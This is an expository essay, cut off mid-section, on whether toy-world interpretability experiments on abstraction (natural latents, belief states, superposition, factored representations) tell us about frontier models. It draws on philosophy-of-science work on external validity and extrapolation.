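# Do toy-world experiments on abstraction tell us about frontier and superhuman AI models?

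## Abstractions, planted structure and toy worlds

Neural networks learn from examples, and nobody specifies in advance which concepts they should form. To study how these concepts form, some machine-learning researchers invent a small artificial data source, train a small network on it, and look inside the network to see how it has organised what it learned. Such a data source is called a toy world, and the experimenters know its rules completely because they wrote them. Researchers use the results to choose between general theories of how learning systems form concepts. But they mostly care about frontier models, which are the most capable models of the leading AI companies, and future systems more capable than people. Frontier models learn in large part from natural data, such as text, images and measurements that no experimenter's rules generated.

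### What an abstraction is

An abstraction is a summary that keeps only some of the information about a system and that someone or something uses to predict or act. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs the cat's position and direction of movement, but not the position of each hair, because the effects of a single hair are lost in noise long before they could make a difference to the mouse. The cat's position and direction are a good abstraction of the cat for the mouse, and they contain only a tiny fraction of the information about the cat.

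A dog in the same room could ignore the hairs for the same reason. A robot vacuum cleaner might not be able to, because what counts as irrelevant depends on what one needs to predict. Examples like this motivate the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different cognitive systems learn roughly the same abstractions because of how the world is built. The hypothesis is central to John Wentworth's research programme in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want them to do. Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed that programme and found that the hypothesis contains two claims that people tend to treat as one.

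The first, which they call the universality hypothesis, is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The second, the redundant information hypothesis, is that the right way to describe natural abstractions mathematically is as functions of information that is repeated many times in the world. For example, you can work out how fast a spinning gear turns from any small patch of it, so its speed is redundant information. The jitter of one particular atom is not redundant, because you have to look at that atom to learn it.

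Evidence for one claim isn't necessarily evidence for the other. Two networks might agree on their concepts for a reason unrelated to redundancy, such as a shared design. Redundancy alone also picks out too much. The gear's temperature, like its speed, can be estimated from any patch, so three times the speed plus twice the temperature is redundant information too, but nobody expects a mind to have a concept for that sum. The universality hypothesis therefore includes a subclaim that the set of abstractions minds use is roughly discrete, with few such blends. Another subclaim is that general-purpose systems can all learn the same natural abstractions. If that is right, the concepts of a future AI more capable than people would not be fundamentally alien to us, although a larger system might track more detail than a human brain can.

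Chan and colleagues surveyed the evidence on universality in 2023, and it was mixed. Different image-recognition networks often develop similar internal circuits. But networks trained to compose elements of mathematical groups learned different representations, even when they had the same design and saw the training data in the same order.

### Why experimenters plant the answer

Many of the quantities that a good abstraction tracks are latent variables, which shape the data but do not appear in it. Ray, Riechers and Shai, in *the geometry of nonergodic composition*, give the example of a text that opens with the words "Do not make". It might come from an instruction manual or a Reddit thread, and the kind of source influences everything that follows, though the text may never mention it.

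A language model that predicts text well probably tracks something like the kind of source a text comes from, but this is hard to show with natural data. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model with nine billion adjustable parameters. Levinson searched its activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input, and picked out 13 groups of internal features that might jointly encode some hidden variable. Likely interpretations of these variables included grammatical person and the formality of the text. Five of the 13 groups passed the main statistical test, but Levinson calls the evidence preliminary because nobody has labels for the variables behind ordinary prose.

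The same procedure worked better in a toy world. Levinson had first run it on a small network trained on data with five known hidden components, and it recovered all five. Because the true values were known, Levinson could also measure how closely the recovered components matched them. The average R² was 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match. Experimenters plant structure to make this kind of check possible. They deliberately build latent variables or relations into the data so that there is a known right answer, but in doing so they also decide what there is to find.

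### Three theories of abstraction

A theory of abstraction is a claim about which summaries a learning system will form and how it will represent them internally. Three such theories recur in toy-world research. They overlap only partly, because the first is mostly about which summaries a system should form and the third is almost entirely about how a network stores them.

**Natural latents.** Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from several observable quantities X₁, …, Xₙ and a latent variable Λ that an observer uses to explain them. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. The mediation condition is

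P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).

In words: once you know Λ, the observables tell you nothing more about one another. The redundancy condition is

H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i,

where H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains, and ε is a small tolerance. In words: each observable on its own is enough to settle Λ, or nearly so. Think of 1,000 rolls of a loaded die, split into two batches of 500. Either batch gives almost the same estimate of how the die is loaded, which is redundancy. And if you already know the loading, the first batch is no help in predicting the second, which is mediation. The loading is therefore an approximate natural latent over the two batches. Over two single rolls it would fail, because one roll says very little about the loading.

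The definition is interesting because of a theorem about translation between minds. Suppose two observers make the same predictions about two observables, and each explains the connection between the observables with a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the first observer can guarantee that her latent is a function of the second observer's, whichever he chooses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. One half of the proof is short. The second observer could choose X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since either trivially satisfies mediation. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, X₁ alone must determine the first observer's latent, and so must X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

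Natural latents do not always exist, and their definition has changed. In a version from March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell required only that any single observable could be dropped without losing information about Λ. This is a weaker condition, so an experiment on "natural latents" has to specify which version it tests. The theorem also covers what observers could guarantee, not what a trained network will do. The expectation that networks will tend to settle on natural latents goes beyond the theorem. Wentworth and Lorell support it with the intuitive argument that a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, and a system with limited bandwidth should favour small variables.

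A **belief state** is a probability distribution over the values of a latent variable, updated with each observation. Ray and colleagues explain it with two coins. Someone secretly picks one and flips it repeatedly, and you have to guess which coin it is. Suppose coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 40%, and you start at even odds. One head raises your belief in coin A to 67%, a second head raises it to 80%, and a tail then lowers it to 57%. According to the belief-state theory, a network that learns to predict a sequence will represent a distribution like this internally.

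Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested the idea on hidden Markov models. These are simple machines that hop at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each hop. If the row of numbers η holds the current belief over the hidden states, and the table T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of emitting symbol x while moving from each state to each other state, then the correct belief after seeing x is

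η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The top of the fraction weighs each state by how well it explains the new symbol, and the bottom rescales the result so that the probabilities again add up to one.

Their main toy world, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief over three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners, and the points an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the network design behind most current language models, to predict the next symbol. They then examined its residual stream, the list of numbers (64 here) that a transformer carries at each position in the sequence and that every layer adds to. A linear map from those 64 numbers to the triangle reproduced the fractal, and a map fitted on 20% of the inputs did about as well on the other 80%. When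 they shuffled which belief belonged to which input and refitted the map, all the points fell to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone does not produce the fractal.

A second process gave a harder test because several of its distinct belief states lead to the same prediction for the next symbol, so a network that stored only what that prediction requires could merge them. The transformer kept them apart. Distances between its internal states closely followed the distances between true beliefs (R² = 0.95) and followed the distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31), although Shai and colleagues found this pattern only when they read all the layers together. The linear form of the encoding is not mathematically necessary. Another researcher had set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved the same task perfectly without encoding the beliefs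 linearly. The networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error, ended up with the linear encoding. The finding therefore reflects both the data and the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

This result may not extend to language models. The hidden processes had three to five states and two or three symbols, while language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments). Shai and colleagues point out that a full belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a large model could hold it only in some compressed form. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) argues more bluntly that transformers' ability to model belief states in a wholly synthetic language does not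 mean they will do so in a real one.

**Features in superposition.** In the third theory, a network contains features, which are properties of the input that it represents as directions in the space of its activations. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can store more than n features by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. Interference matters little if each feature is rarely active, because two features are then seldom active at once. In their simplest toy world, a network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When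 each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

To undo superposition, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features drawn from a large learned dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested three kinds on data that mixed 3,200 planted features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for 67 to 73% of the variance, but recovered almost none of the planted features. On a real language model, an experimenter would have seen the fairly good reconstruction but had no list of true features to check the learned ones against. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, treat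 planted data as a lower bound, because a tool that fails where the theory's assumptions hold by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. Success on planted data is much weaker evidence of how a tool will perform on a real model.

### One toy verdict in full

Toy-world experiments can produce results that favour one theory of abstraction over another. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) provides a recent and unusually clean example. It takes up the compression problem that the 2024 experiment left open, and tests whether a network in a world of several parts holds one big belief about the whole or a separate small belief about each part.

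Two lamps in separate closed rooms, each either on or off, show the difference between a joint and a factored belief. A joint belief assigns a probability to each of the four combinations. The four numbers must add up to one, so three of them are free. A factored belief holds only two numbers, the chance that the first lamp is on and the chance that the second is. If the lamps are unrelated, two numbers are enough. With chances of 0.7 and 0.4, for example, the chance that both are on is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the other combinations follow in the same way. If one switch controls both lamps and its position is unknown, each lamp is on with probability 0.5. The factored belief is then the same as it would be for two unrelated lamps about which you know nothing, and it leaves out the fact that the lamps are always both on or both off.

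With two lamps, the factored form saves one dimension. It saves far more in a toy world built by Shai and colleagues, which runs five hidden processes side by side. Three are versions of Mess3, and two are Bloch Walks, which a single quantum bit can simulate but no hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can. The state of knowledge about each process is a list of three numbers. A joint representation therefore needs 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 numbers, and normalisation removes one, as it did with the lamps, leaving 242 free dimensions. A factored representation normalises each process separately, which leaves two free dimensions per process and 5 × 2 = 10 in all.

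The data does not show the five processes separately. At every step, each of the three Mess3 processes emits one of three sub-symbols and each of the two Bloch Walks emits one of four, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible combinations. Each combination is encoded as a single integer token, and one further token marks the start of a sequence. Nothing in a token such as 347 indicates that it combines five sub-symbols, so the network has to learn this from which tokens tend to follow which.

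Shai and colleagues trained four-layer transformers with a 120-dimensional residual stream on short sequences from this world. They counted the dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variance in the activations. A joint representation should need 135 dimensions and a factored one 10. The count was around 100 before training, dropped below 10 during training, then rose slightly and levelled off at 11. Linear maps from the activations recovered the correct belief about each of the five processes.

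The factored theory also requires the five beliefs to occupy separate directions, at right angles to one another. To check this, Shai and colleagues varied one process at a time while holding the other four fixed. Measured separately, the five processes used a total of 14 dimensions, but together they used 12. The two figures would be equal if the directions were perfectly separate, so the separation is close but not exact.

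The networks in the main result might have factored the world for lack of space, because a residual stream 120 numbers wide can't hold a joint representation in 242 dimensions, or even the 135 that cover most of it. But a control network with a residual stream 480 numbers wide, easily enough for the joint form, still learned the factored one. This was a proper test of inductive bias, since the processes were independent and both forms would have predicted equally well. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, showed the same bias more weakly. A small one needed about 10 dimensions, as the transformers did, but one twice as wide settled at around 16.

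Strict independence is a demanding assumption, and Shai and colleagues relaxed it in two stages. In the first, the processes formed a chain in which each depended on the outputs of those before it. An observer who had seen the tokens could still track each process separately without losing information. The transformer again used about 10 dimensions.

In the second stage they added noise that made the factored form wrong. With probability ε, they replaced the true token with a random one. An observer who sees token 347 can then no longer tell whether it is genuine. A genuine token gives information about all five processes at once, while a random one gives information about none. The beliefs about the five processes therefore depend on one another, and a network that keeps them separate loses information that would improve its predictions.

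The transformers began by keeping them apart anyway. At every noise level, up to the replacement of half of all tokens, the activations collapsed to roughly 10 dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. They later spread into more dimensions, slightly with noise of 5% or less and substantially from 10% upwards. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring the world into parts, strong enough to make them less accurate for a while. But the noisy runs are evidence about the order in which a network learns things. Under heavy noise the networks eventually moved away from the purely factored form, and a network that trains for much longer on richer data might move further. The wide network with independent processes is better evidence for a lasting preference, though in that case the factored form lost no accuracy.

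Within its toy world, the result is about as firm as such results get, because the two theories predict numbers that are far apart and the measurement is close to one of them. Shai and colleagues suggest in their abstract that "interpretable low dimensional structure may persist even in models trained on complex data", and in their conclusion they call it plausible that the finding carries over to larger models. Frontier models would then be the target system, the large or future model that a toy result is supposed to tell us about. Whether the finding also holds there is a question of external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the setting that produced it.

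Shai and colleagues argue that a frontier model should be under extreme pressure to factor, because factoring saves more dimensions the more parts a world has. Representing twenty three-state processes would take about 3.5 billion dimensions in joint form and 40 in factored form, and no residual stream has billions of dimensions. But this argument shows only that a large model has to compress its beliefs somehow. Dividing the world into nearly independent parts is a good way to do that if the world has such parts, as the toy world did by design. Ray, Riechers and Shai, who all worked on the factoring experiment too, expect real data to be messier, with many more sources, some sharing most of their structure, some sharing almost none, and many in between.

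## The argument from a toy world to a large model, premise by premise

Researchers who draw conclusions about a frontier model from a five-process toy world are making a kind of inference that is common in other sciences. Biologists use a chemical's effects on rats to infer its effects on people, and economists use games that students play in a laboratory to infer how markets work. Philosophers of science have asked for decades when such inferences are justified.

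### Internal validity, external validity and realism

Guala (2003), in *Experimental Localism and External Validity*, calls an experimental finding that A causes B internally valid if A really causes B in the experiment, and externally valid if A also causes B in other circumstances of interest. For a toy world, internal validity means that the verdict is true of the toy world. The wide control network in the factoring experiment was a check on this, because it ruled out lack of space as the cause.

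How closely an experiment resembles its target is a separate matter from whether its results carry over. Mice and rats resemble people about equally, but rats turned out to be the better guide to how one mould toxin affects people. Very unrealistic experiments can also reveal a general pattern. In *Experiments in Economics*, Guala and Mittone describe a game in which participants decided over 60 rounds how much tax to pay, with occasional audits. Right after an audit they paid much less, as if a second audit had become unlikely. The same mistake appeared in a game about turning numbered wheels, which had nothing to do with tax. Guala and Mittone still warn that the mistake might not appear in real tax returns, because some governments audit people with erratic payments more often.

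Many methodologists believe that experimenters have to give up external validity to gain internal validity, and many also believe that a result must be internally valid to be externally valid. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller (2010), in *Why a Trade-Off?*, argue that these beliefs are hard to reconcile. If the second is true, a flawed experiment has no external validity to lose when the flaw is fixed. They also find the usual complaint about "artificial" experiments too vague. Calling a toy world artificial is therefore a weak objection unless the critic names something it lacks and explains why adding it would change the result. People who rely on toy worlds have to be specific too. Guala points out that researchers can do little about a general worry that a result may not hold outside the laboratory, and that they need to name a target before they can look for errors.

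### Four premises

Suppose that in some toy world, networks formed the abstractions that one theory predicts and not those that its rival predicts. Four premises take this verdict to a system more capable than people:

1. Measurement premise: the property that researchers scored in the toy network is the same property that they score, or would score, in the target system.
2. Data premise: the toy world contains whatever in natural data decides which abstractions a network forms.
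3. Learner premise: the inductive bias that decided the outcome persists in larger networks that train for longer.
4. Range premise: the regularity continues past human ability.

The first three premises are enough for a conclusion about large models that already exist. If one of the premises is false, the theory may still be true of the target system, but the toy-world result is no longer a reason to believe it.

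The measurement premise fails if researchers use one name for two properties. *Case Study*, a web page that grades the evidence for superposition, describes a possible example. In toy networks, researchers read feature directions directly from the weights and check that the interference between them matches the theory. In language models, they mostly rely on indirect signs, such as a sparse autoencoder finding more features than the model has neurons. But an autoencoder can also find that many because of how it works. Medical researchers have had similar trouble. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 37 stroke treatments whose benefits shrank between animal studies and large human trials, partly because the studies measured different outcomes.

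The factoring experiment shows how the data premise can fail. When Shai and colleagues replaced enough of the tokens with random ones, the networks eventually moved away from the purely factored form. If the hidden variables behind natural text are entangled in a similar way, a toy world with independent parts leads to the wrong conclusion. Animal studies in medicine have had a similar mismatch. Researchers often tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, while the typical patient is old and has several illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals received drugs after about 9.5 minutes and people after about 19.4 minutes.

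An animal has one advantage over a toy world. Athéa and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms*, note that a living organism contains all of its variables, including undiscovered ones, whereas a computational model may omit something crucial. A toy world contains only the rules that someone wrote, but the network that learns from it is a real, though small, transformer. Toy experiments therefore have a stronger initial case for the learner premise than for the data premise.

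The learner premise can still fail, because a bias may weaken as networks grow. In the factoring experiment, the wider recurrent network used more dimensions than the small one for the same toy world, which is weak evidence of this.

On the range premise, *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) discusses a drug trial that excludes everyone over 60. The result probably holds for a patient of 61 but may not hold for one of 90. The drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65, then killed a significant number of elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and liver function declines in frail old people. A model's abstractions could change for a comparable reason once it exceeds human ability. Language models learn largely from text that people wrote, which may partly explain why their concepts resemble ours.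 A system that goes far beyond what people know has to get some of its concepts from elsewhere.

Ineichen and colleagues measured how often inferences of this kind succeed in animal research, covering 367 therapies for 54 diseases. Among therapies first tested on animals more than ten years earlier, 50% reached some human study, 40% reached a randomised trial and 5% won regulatory approval. Yet they put the agreement between positive results in animals and in people at 86%. The 5% and 86% figures are compatible because a therapy can do well in an early human trial and still never become a treatment. Effects also tend to be smaller in people. One virus made 80 to 100% of tumours regress in animals, but only 0 to 24% in people. By analogy, large transformers could still lean towards factoring even if the tidy dimension counts from the toy world do not hold for them.

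### The extrapolator's circle

The obvious way to defend the premises is to study the target system, but this leads to a puzzle that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) illustrates it with an experiment in population A that shows X causes Y by way of Z. Before applying this result to population B, researchers need to know that the same mechanism operates there. But if they know that in B, X leads to Z and Z leads to Y, they already know that X causes Y in B and didn't need the experiment in A.

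The same problem arises with toy worlds. To show that the factoring experiment is relevant to a frontier model, you would want to know which latent variables the model tracks, how strongly they depend on one another and how the model stores them. But if you knew all that, you would already know whether the model factors its world.

Steel uses the term simple induction for the policy of assuming that a result carries over unless there is a reason to think otherwise. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott points out that this policy makes extrapolation easier to justify when researchers know less about a model and its target, because they are aware of fewer differences between the two.

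Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the mechanism in the model organism step by step, then compare it with the target only at the stages where important differences are most likely. His main example is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that caused cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer, and an experiment on people would have been unethical. So researchers compared how the three species metabolise the toxin. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice neutralised the toxin very effectively, while rats and people did not. In rats the product then bound to DNA, and the affected cells often had a particular mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in the laboratory. They could conclude that the rat was the better model without tracing the toxin's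 effects as far as a tumour in a living person.

Researchers can learn more by comparing the species at a bottleneck, a late stage that all of the toxin's effects must pass through. If exposure changes that stage in both species, any differences earlier in the chain were too small to block the effect.

Howick and colleagues think that Steel has not escaped the circle. They argue that researchers learned about human metabolism by studying human material, which made the rodents redundant. On their view, the model adds nothing at the stages where someone has checked the target. This seems too strong because, as they note, the human studies used laboratory samples and did not measure clinical outcomes. The experimental evidence linking the toxin to tumours came from the rats.

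Their other objection, that researchers may not know about every path around the bottleneck, is harder to answer. Doctors once gave certain heart patients drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, expecting this to reduce sudden deaths. In a randomised trial, 4.5% of patients given one of two such drugs died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, against 1.2% on placebo, because the drugs also set off a harmful mechanism that nobody had suspected. A large model could likewise contain a neat factored representation but make its predictions largely by some other route.

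Khosrowi distinguishes attributive from predictive extrapolation, a difference that matters for future AI systems. The aflatoxin case was attributive because both the exposure and the cancers had already occurred in people, and the question was whether one caused the other. Predictive extrapolation concerns something that has not happened yet in the target. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region, and a government wants to distribute them in another. Whether they work depends on whether people hang them over beds or use them for fishing, and researchers can't learn this from existing data if nobody in the second region has ever received a net. Researchers can still test some parts of the mechanism by checking whether the insecticide on the nets kills local mosquitoes and asking people what they would do with a net.

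Current frontier models are closer to the aflatoxin case, since researchers with access can look inside them. Systems that nobody has built are like the region without nets. Existing models can provide evidence for the first three premises, but the range premise has to rest partly on prediction.

Following comparative process tracing, researchers could test the factoring verdict on a frontier model without a full list of its latent variables. They could label two variables in ordinary text, such as a document's language and its subject, measure how strongly the two depend on each other, and check whether the model stores them in separate directions. A failure on either test would be informative. Success would support the verdict only for those two variables.

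### Moving the experiment towards the target

In *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, Guala (2010) calls Steel's account the best analysis of extrapolation so far, but suggests that some extrapolations may not need it. His earlier work describes another approach, in which experimenters change the experiment until it shares the features of the target that might matter.

Preference reversals are one example. Many people choose lottery X over lottery Y and then put a higher price on Y, which violates standard economic theory. Some economists suspected that this happens only in laboratories, so experimenters added features of real markets. They let participants repeat their choices and trade, and they introduced arbitrage, in which someone exploits the inconsistency to take the participant's money. No single feature removed the reversals completely, but repetition and arbitrage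 together nearly did. Guala concludes only that the result applies to markets with these features. It doesn't extend to the housing market, because most people buy a house only once or twice in their lives and nobody repeatedly takes their money until they learn to be consistent.

Experimenters can go further if they start from one specific market. In 1986 John Kagel and Dan Levin reproduced in the laboratory an alleged failure in Gulf of Mexico oil lease auctions. They used the same auction rules, simulated the uncertainty about what a lease is worth, and recruited professional executives. Guala finds their result convincing because the experiment was so similar to the real auctions.

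Shai and colleagues moved in this direction by adding dependence and noise to their toy world. Semi-synthetic experiments, which plant known structure in otherwise realistic data, go further. But every realistic detail makes it harder to tell what caused the result. Guala and Mittone therefore recommend a series of experiments that begins with a bare design and gradually becomes more concrete. As a toy world's data become more natural, they may also contain structure that nobody planted, in which case the experimenter no longer knows the complete right answer.

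### What exactly carries over

A toy verdict can bundle together several claims, and some may carry over when others do not. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which a finding about the inside of one language model might hold in another. Many such findings concern attention heads, the components of a transformer that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The heads in a layer have no natural order, so the third head in one model has no reason to do the same job as the third head in another. Trott therefore asks which of these five things the models share:

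- Function: components in both models do the same job, wherever they are.
- Position: the components sit at a similar depth, for example in the middle layers.
- Development: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Relations: they interact with other components in the same way. An induction head, which helps a model continue a repeated phrase, works together with a head that attends to the previous token.
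- Configuration: they correspond to similar geometric arrangements in the weights or activations.

The conclusion about factoring contains at least three kinds of claim. The functional claim is that the network tracks each process correctly. The claim about configuration is that the five beliefs lie in nearly separate directions. The claim about development is that networks under noise start out factored and later spread into more dimensions. A large model might track many latent variables correctly but store them in a different geometry.

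Trott tested two of the five, development and position, on heads that attend to the previous token. The models came from Pythia, a family of open English language models, in sizes of 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size had nine versions trained from different random seeds, so there were 36 models in all. Trott gave each of them sentences from ten English stories at 16 points in training and computed, for every head,

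R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1),

where n is the number of tokens in the sentence and A(i, j) is the share of attention that the head gives to token j when it processes token i. R is therefore the average share that goes to the token immediately before.

In all four model sizes, heads that attend strongly to the previous token emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion of the roughly 300 billion tokens used in training. A single curve fitted to the highest score in each model at each step accounted for 95% of the variance. Larger models developed the behaviour slightly earlier, more steeply and to a higher peak. The heads' location was much less consistent than their timing. In the smallest model, the strongest ones formed in layer 3 under some seeds and in layer 4 under others, and the four sizes shared only a loose tendency to peak in the middle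 layers.

This is some evidence for the learner premise, but only over a thirtyfold range of model sizes and for an easy case. Almost any system that predicts text benefits from looking at the previous token, and Trott chose these heads partly for that reason. All 36 models learned from the same natural data, so the experiment doesn't test whether a result from synthetic data would carry over.

Trott also did not test whether the heads do the same job, because the score measures where a head attends, not what the model does with the information. In biology, similar genes can also do different jobs. Athéa and Heck describe a gene for an important protein in the connections between nerve cells. A distant relative of animals has a very similar gene, but its protein sits in the cell nucleus and does something unrelated. They conclude that comparing results from several organisms is a better way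 to judge how far a finding extends than assuming in advance that related organisms work alike.

Trott also considers the objection that automated tools will soon make extrapolation unnecessary, because researchers could examine every new model directly. He replies that researchers would still need a theory of which models resemble one another, and in what respects, to make sense of all the results. The objection is weaker for systems that don't exist yet, because the tools can't examine them.

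## Whether the same property is measured in small and large models

Unlike the factoring experiment, a frontier model has no known right answer to check results against. Researchers who study large models therefore isolate the part of a network that performs some task, score how similar two networks are, or break activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. The measurement premise holds only if these methods measure the property that the toy experiment scored. But even in a network small enough to check completely, more than one answer may meet the usual criteria.

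### Thousands of explanations for one small network

XOR is a rule that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. There are several ways to compute it. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, and asked how it did so. The network was small enough for them to list its possible circuits, meaning the parts of it that might carry out the task.

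Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies that interpretability researchers use on larger networks. The first starts with a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour by itself, and then looks for logical steps, such as AND or OR, that fit the activity of each neuron in it. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The second strategy starts with an algorithm and searches for neurons that correspond to its intermediate steps. Changing a step in the algorithm must affect the output in the same way as changing the matching neurons. Two different algorithms passed this test perfectly, with a total of 159 ways to match their steps to neurons.

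Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training one network on several logical rules at once reduced the number, at least up to four rules, as the researchers had expected, because a network with more to do has less spare capacity. A frontier model is far larger than these networks and does far more tasks, so the two trends would have opposite effects on the number of explanations, and we can't tell from this experiment which effect would be larger.

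Having several explanations for the same network may be harmless if the aim is only to predict or control it. In classical mechanics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations start from different quantities and make the same predictions. But choosing between theories of abstraction means making a claim about what is inside the network, so it requires a measurement that contradicts at least one of the theories. The factoring experiment had one, because the joint and factored theories predicted very different numbers of dimensions.

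In real language models, too, the same task can yield more than one circuit, though the consequences may be milder. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so after A B C D … A B C, the right answer is D. The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control, and ran an automatic circuit finder three times for each condition in each model. The 75 circuits differed between bands and between repeated runs on the same band.

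Bayat Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on every band and found that connections the finder had selected for only one band helped on the others too. The differences between the circuits therefore don't show that the models handle rare and common words by different mechanisms. In all models except the smallest, a core of connections common to most bands was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests found two mechanisms.

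They also found that a circuit's accuracy depends heavily on how one tests it. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of the components in a circuit, including those the circuit-finding method rejected. Keeping them all raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Two researchers could therefore report "circuit accuracy" for a toy network and a language model but be measuring very different things.

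### One algorithm, different representations

Two networks can also use the same general method but differ in the details, as in the group-arithmetic result that Chan, Lang and Jenner counted against universality. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on tasks such as combining rearrangements of five objects. Doing two of the 120 possible rearrangements in a row has the same effect as a single one, which the network had to predict.

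The networks solved this with matrices. A representation, in the mathematical sense, assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each rearrangement a so that multiplying matrices mirrors combining rearrangements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each candidate answer c the score

tr ρ(abc⁻¹),

where tr is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal and c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c. If c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ leaves everything in place and the score is at its highest. The same algorithm works for adding hours on a clock. There the matrices are rotations, and the score for a candidate c is 2 cos(ω(a + b − c)), which peaks when c equals a + b. The number ω sets how far each hour turns the circle.

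A network can use any of a group's several representations, or a combination of them. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in their random seed. Most relied on two representations, usually a one-dimensional and a four-dimensional one, but some used others or more than two. None used the six-dimensional one. They had expected networks to prefer simpler representations, but found only a loose tendency to do so. They concluded that their results support weak universality, in which networks share general principles, but not strong universality, in which networks share the same features and circuits.

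Networks have more in common when they are described more abstractly. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks with different designs, which earlier researchers had interpreted in different ways, all approximate one classical method for clock arithmetic, which splits a sum into several smaller ones and combines the answers. Whether two networks "learned the same abstraction" therefore depends on the level of description. To test whether a toy result holds in a large model, researchers should choose that level before they look at the large model. Otherwise they can keep making the description more abstract until the two match.

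### Scoring the similarity of two networks

Large networks are too big to analyze this completely, so researchers often compare them with each other instead. They can't match neurons one by one, because neurons, like attention heads, have no natural order, and one network may have more neurons than the other. But they can give both networks the same items and check whether both represent the same items as similar.

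Suppose each of n items produces a list of d numbers in a network. Multiplying two such lists number by number and adding up the results gives an inner product, which serves as a measure of how similar the network makes the two items. All the inner products together form a table with n rows and n columns. A common score called linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares the tables K and L from two networks, after subtracting averages:

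CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all entries. The score is 1 when the tables match up to an overall scale.

Mutual nearest neighbours, or mKNN, is a simpler measure. For each item, you list its k nearest neighbours in each network and find the fraction that appear on both lists. The score is the average of this fraction over all items. It doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are.

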